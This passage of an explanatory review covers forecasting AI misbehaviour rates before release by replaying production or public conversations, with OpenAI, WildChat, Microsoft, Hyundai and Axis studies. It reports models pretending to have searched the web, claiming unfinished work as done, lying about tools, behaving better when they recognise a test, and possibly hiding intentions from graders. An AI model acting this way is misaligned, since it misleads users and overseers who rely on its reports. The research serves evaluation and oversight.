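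The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from the previous model's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found a mistake in how they had converted the results of the past-failure prompts into rates. With the mistake corrected, the simulation outperformed those prompts on six of nine kinds, down from eight. They therefore do not treat their final statistical test of that comparison as confirmatory, although its p-value is 0.047.

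### Changed inputs and imperfect simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation differs from real use. For example, a web search may return something different the second time. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on old conversations with GPT-5.2 and on new ones with GPT-5.4 itself. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

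forecast / actual rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / actual rate)

In the first ratio, the model and the simulation are the same, and only the inputs differ. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures the quality of the simulation.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking case. The researchers suspect that they processed the requests differently from OpenAI's live service, and they have since corrected the difference.

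Conversations from a few weeks or months earlier were a fair guide to how the next model would behave, which is encouraging for testers who want to reuse production inputs. But the models were closely related and had similar tools, and a major new feature could attract requests that no old conversation contains. Misbehaviour rates also varied while each model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations might have been better.

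OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the method to a later release, comparing a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5 so that errors common to both cancel. Simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error of a factor of 1.2, which measures only the quality of the simulation, not the effect of changed inputs. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much since then. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only release in these publications with a forecast that OpenAI committed to before seeing the outcome and later checked.

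### Past failures, distant inputs and rare disasters

GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 15.9% of the rival prompts about hate, but only 38 of every 100,000 of its replies in production contained hateful content, a rate about 400 times lower. A set built to find failures can therefore greatly overestimate how often they occur in production. OpenAI chose the rival prompts for past failures, not for their distance from the training data, so the comparison does not directly test the distance rule. But a set of distant conversations would have a similar weakness, because it would exclude ordinary conversations.

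Developers also try to fix the failures they know about, so a new model may improve on the old prompts without improving elsewhere. This could explain some of the wrong directions.

Random samples of conversations, by contrast, can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, puts the limit of the company's experiments at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A severe failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore keeps its stress tests, in which people or programs deliberately try to provoke severe failures. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this by weighting, as in the stratified designs described earlier.

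Production inputs are also better than invented ones because a model is less likely to recognise them as a test and behave better than usual. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

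Replaying an input is harder when the model can act. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 work sessions of OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, that figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Testers of agents therefore have to store the context of an input, such as the code and tool responses, along with the input itself.

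### The same method with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot sample OpenAI's traffic, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting the collectors publish their chats without identifying details. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations at random, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in production.

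Comparing WildChat with recent production conversations helps show how much the choice of inputs matters, because the models, graders and outcomes are the same. Williams and colleagues ran WildChat for three of the models and report an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production conversations. WildChat also predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Its inputs, which were two or three years old, thus gave usable but clearly worse forecasts.

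In the larger comparison with five models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Testing on WildChat messages also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the actual one, although people wrote those messages before either the model or the behaviour existed. Old inputs can therefore expose a new failure if it depends mainly on the model.

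WildChat was much less useful for misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll say that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to such tasks than for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The forecasts for these six were also significantly worse in a separate statistical test.

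Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Random everyday chats may therefore reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll also raise the more cautious explanation that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common, minor failures. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that testers could do without Petri's harder inputs.

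### Microsoft's descriptions of private requests

Microsoft faces a stricter limit than OpenAI because its developers often cannot look at customers' requests at all. In ProxyDrift, a system built by Levit and colleagues, a language model inside the protected environment reads each request and describes it by 17 fields, such as the user's intent, the subject and the formality of the language. Software adds four more, such as the length and the types of attached files. Only these 21 fields leave the protected environment. Most have unordered categories, and the others, including length, have ordered levels.

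The developers compare production with a test set one field at a time. If P and Q are the two lists of shares and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

D = √{ [½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)] / ln 2 }

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to measure how badly a model fits a distribution. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no level in common. A raw distance is hard to interpret, so the system reassigns the test set's shares to the levels at random, 50,000 times, and computes

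alignment = 1 − D / average D after shuffling

with negative values set to zero. Suppose 90% of production requests are for Word documents and 10% for spreadsheets, while the test set has 60% and 40%. D is 0.30. Swapping the test set's two shares gives 0.46, so the average over shuffles is 0.38 and the alignment is 1 − 0.30/0.38, or 0.21.

This correction heavily penalizes evenly spread test sets. If a test set has equal numbers of Word documents and spreadsheets, shuffling changes nothing and the alignment is zero, even if production is split 51% to 49%. A tester who deliberately covers rare levels as thoroughly as common ones would get the worst possible score.

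The overall score is a weighted average over the fields. Experts set the weights, and the system reduces the weight of any field that largely repeats another. For requests to create spreadsheets, Microsoft's old hand-made test set scored 0.284 against a week of production traffic in April 2026. Levit and colleagues then generated two sets of about 1,000 artificial descriptions. The set that drew each field independently scored 0.897, and the set that used a Chow–Liu tree to keep linked fields together scored 0.917. Another language model turns these descriptions into written requests, which developers can read and use as tests without seeing any customer's words.

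The scores near 0.9 are weak evidence that the tests are realistic, because the generator copies the same shares that the score checks. The first set ignored every link between fields and still scored almost as high as the second, so the score would barely change if an important combination were missing. The low score of the old test set is more informative. The accuracy of Microsoft's spreadsheet agent, graded by a language model from 1 to 5, fell from 4.29 on the old set to 3.71 on a synthetic one. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set overstated the agent's accuracy. That is plausible, but the synthetic requests could also be harder than real ones, and the paper does not give the agent's score on real requests.

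### What the descriptions leave out

The 21 fields record that a user attached a spreadsheet but not what it contains, although a strange spreadsheet may be what makes the agent fail. Levit and colleagues leave attached documents and the agent's own output to future work. A new kind of request also has to go into an existing level or into "other", where it will look like every other request that did not fit, so testers can see from this data that "other" has grown but not why.

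Turning a description into a request also loses details. The team had a language model write requests from 450 descriptions and then classified the requests again. The second classification often labelled rarer emotions, such as curiosity and uncertainty, as "neutral". In a separate test of 100 human and 100 artificial requests, a language model given hints about typical signs of artificial text recognised 91% of the human requests, helped by typing errors and switches between languages. The artificial requests presumably contain fewer of these, which is a serious gap in a robustness test.

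Descriptions can still lead developers to failures when they include the right field. For questions about Excel files, Microsoft added fields that record whether the answer depends on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling. Users gave more negative feedback in all four groups, although no single difference was statistically significant. Developers then found that the software often removed this information before passing the file to the model. After they restored much of it, the model gave satisfactory answers in eight of 20 sampled cases that users had rated badly. There was no control group, so some of the eight might have improved on a second attempt without the change, but accuracy also rose on public tests. Selecting inputs by their distance from the training data could have missed this fault, since questions about formulas are common in a spreadsheet program.

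### Companies that tried distance scores

Few published accounts describe teams selecting test inputs by distance. The clearest is Kim and colleagues' study with Hyundai, which used video from a data-collection vehicle rather than production data from customers' cars. Its results are among the best evidence for selecting by distance. The more surprising an image was by Mahalanobis distance, the worse the network tended to segment it, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.72 for lanes, road markings, vehicles and the road surface. The most surprising images often showed complicated shadows, several vehicles, or headlights at night.

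Kim and colleagues then asked how much labelling Hyundai could avoid by accepting the network's output for the least surprising images. If engineers skipped half of the images, fewer than 5% of those skipped would have a serious error (predicted and true areas overlapping by less than half) in vehicles, lanes or road markings. The engineers would then label images with more errors, as the distance rule intends, but the network's measured accuracy would be slightly too high because they would count every skipped image as correct.

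Choosing surprising images for retraining gave no consistent benefit. The table shows the overlap between predicted and true vehicle bodies after the team added images to a training set of 16,750. The overlap was 0.383 without any additions.

| Images added | Most surprising | Least surprising | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

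Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance. Adding any of these images helped far more than which ones were added.

The camera maker Axis Communications considered surprise scores but chose something else. In *Exploring ML testing in practice*, Song, Borg and colleagues (2022) brought together four researchers and four Axis practitioners to look for useful methods among 180 studies of machine-learning testing. The group most wanted to know how to test a dataset. Five studies came closest to answering that question, including the paper that introduced surprise adequacy, but none was ready for Axis to use.

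The practitioners did not consider surprise adequacy relevant to their work. Song and colleagues do not record why, but the reason may be that the practitioners develop software that counts people in places such as shopping malls, where it needs to be right on average. Missing someone in an unusual hat hardly changes the hourly total, so a test set full of odd cases would measure something their customers do not need. Song and colleagues suggest that underrepresented scenes could be more interesting for people counting than very rare ones. They note that the priorities are reversed for Axis's security cameras, which need to catch rare cases such as an intruder crawling beneath the camera.

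Another team at Axis tried surprise adequacy as a guide to collecting more data, compared it with other measures, and adopted one designed to find mislabelled images, partly because of computing time. Axis has between 100,000 and ten million images, many in high resolution, while researchers often test their methods on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The Mahalanobis version was developed at Hyundai to solve this problem, so the objection applies mainly to the original scores. Faster calculation would not fix any mismatch between surprise adequacy and the task of counting people.

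Engineers can also measure distance for a whole operating condition instead of for single inputs. Windmann and colleagues recommend building industrial stress tests from slices of real data, such as one machine or one production batch, and ranking the slices by how far their distributions lie from the training data. Because each slice corresponds to a known condition, a failure is easier to investigate. The paper does not report how well this ranking finds failures in a factory.

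Some companies test without replaying production inputs. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated customers before real customers use them. The developers report that 100 simulated conversations take less than ten minutes and that the tests caught faulty tool calls. They value the simulation as a guide to development decisions rather than as a perfect reproduction of production, and they still base the decision to deploy on results with real customers.

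### Traffic that testers cannot select

Testers can select only from the inputs they are allowed to use. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, employees' chats, requests from other companies' software and sessions with the coding agent Codex, although a separate study used employees' coding sessions. They also left out conversations with attached files for technical reasons. Software removed account details and identifying information from the remaining conversations.

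Their sample is random within the remaining traffic, but the excluded traffic has no chance of being selected, so weighting cannot correct for its absence, as with a hard distance cut-off. The excluded traffic probably differs from the rest, because people may choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects, and other companies' software sends requests that no person would type. WildChat has a similar problem, since people who agree to publish their conversations probably avoid private matters. Removing names and addresses also changes the inputs and makes it harder to test how a model handles personal information.

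Privacy protection conflicts with the distance rule because unusual inputs are often the easiest to trace to a person. For example, perhaps only one customer on a given day buys a boat with a fuel card, while thousands pay €40 at a supermarket. Removing records shared by only a few people would remove many of the inputs that testers most want. Microsoft's system avoids storing such requests, so when its fields show a strange combination, the developers cannot open the original to find out whether it was a new use, a mistake or an attack.

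A bank can usually inspect its own payments to prevent fraud, so its testers may face fewer of these limits. They should still record how many payments each exclusion removes and which merchants or countries it affects, and state that their error rate applies only to the remaining payments.

### What one company's traffic can show

OpenAI repeated its measurements after release and found that one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, which no test on a fixed dataset would have revealed. But it used the same graders before and after release. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools, both the forecast and the measured rate will be half the true rate, and the forecast will look accurate. The graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of misbehaviour, so a model that concealed its intentions there could escape detection both times.

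The results also come from one family of models over eight months, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. The results support using random production inputs to forecast common failures of a chatbot whose replies a grader can judge. They are much weaker evidence for fraud detection, where labels arrive late and fraudsters will change tactics once they learn what the classifier blocks.

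The bank's choice also remains largely untested by these companies' experience, because none of them reports how many failures distant production inputs reveal compared with the same number of random ones. OpenAI compared random conversations with past failures, and Microsoft compared synthetic requests with a hand-made set. Hyundai did compare surprising images with random ones, but only for retraining.
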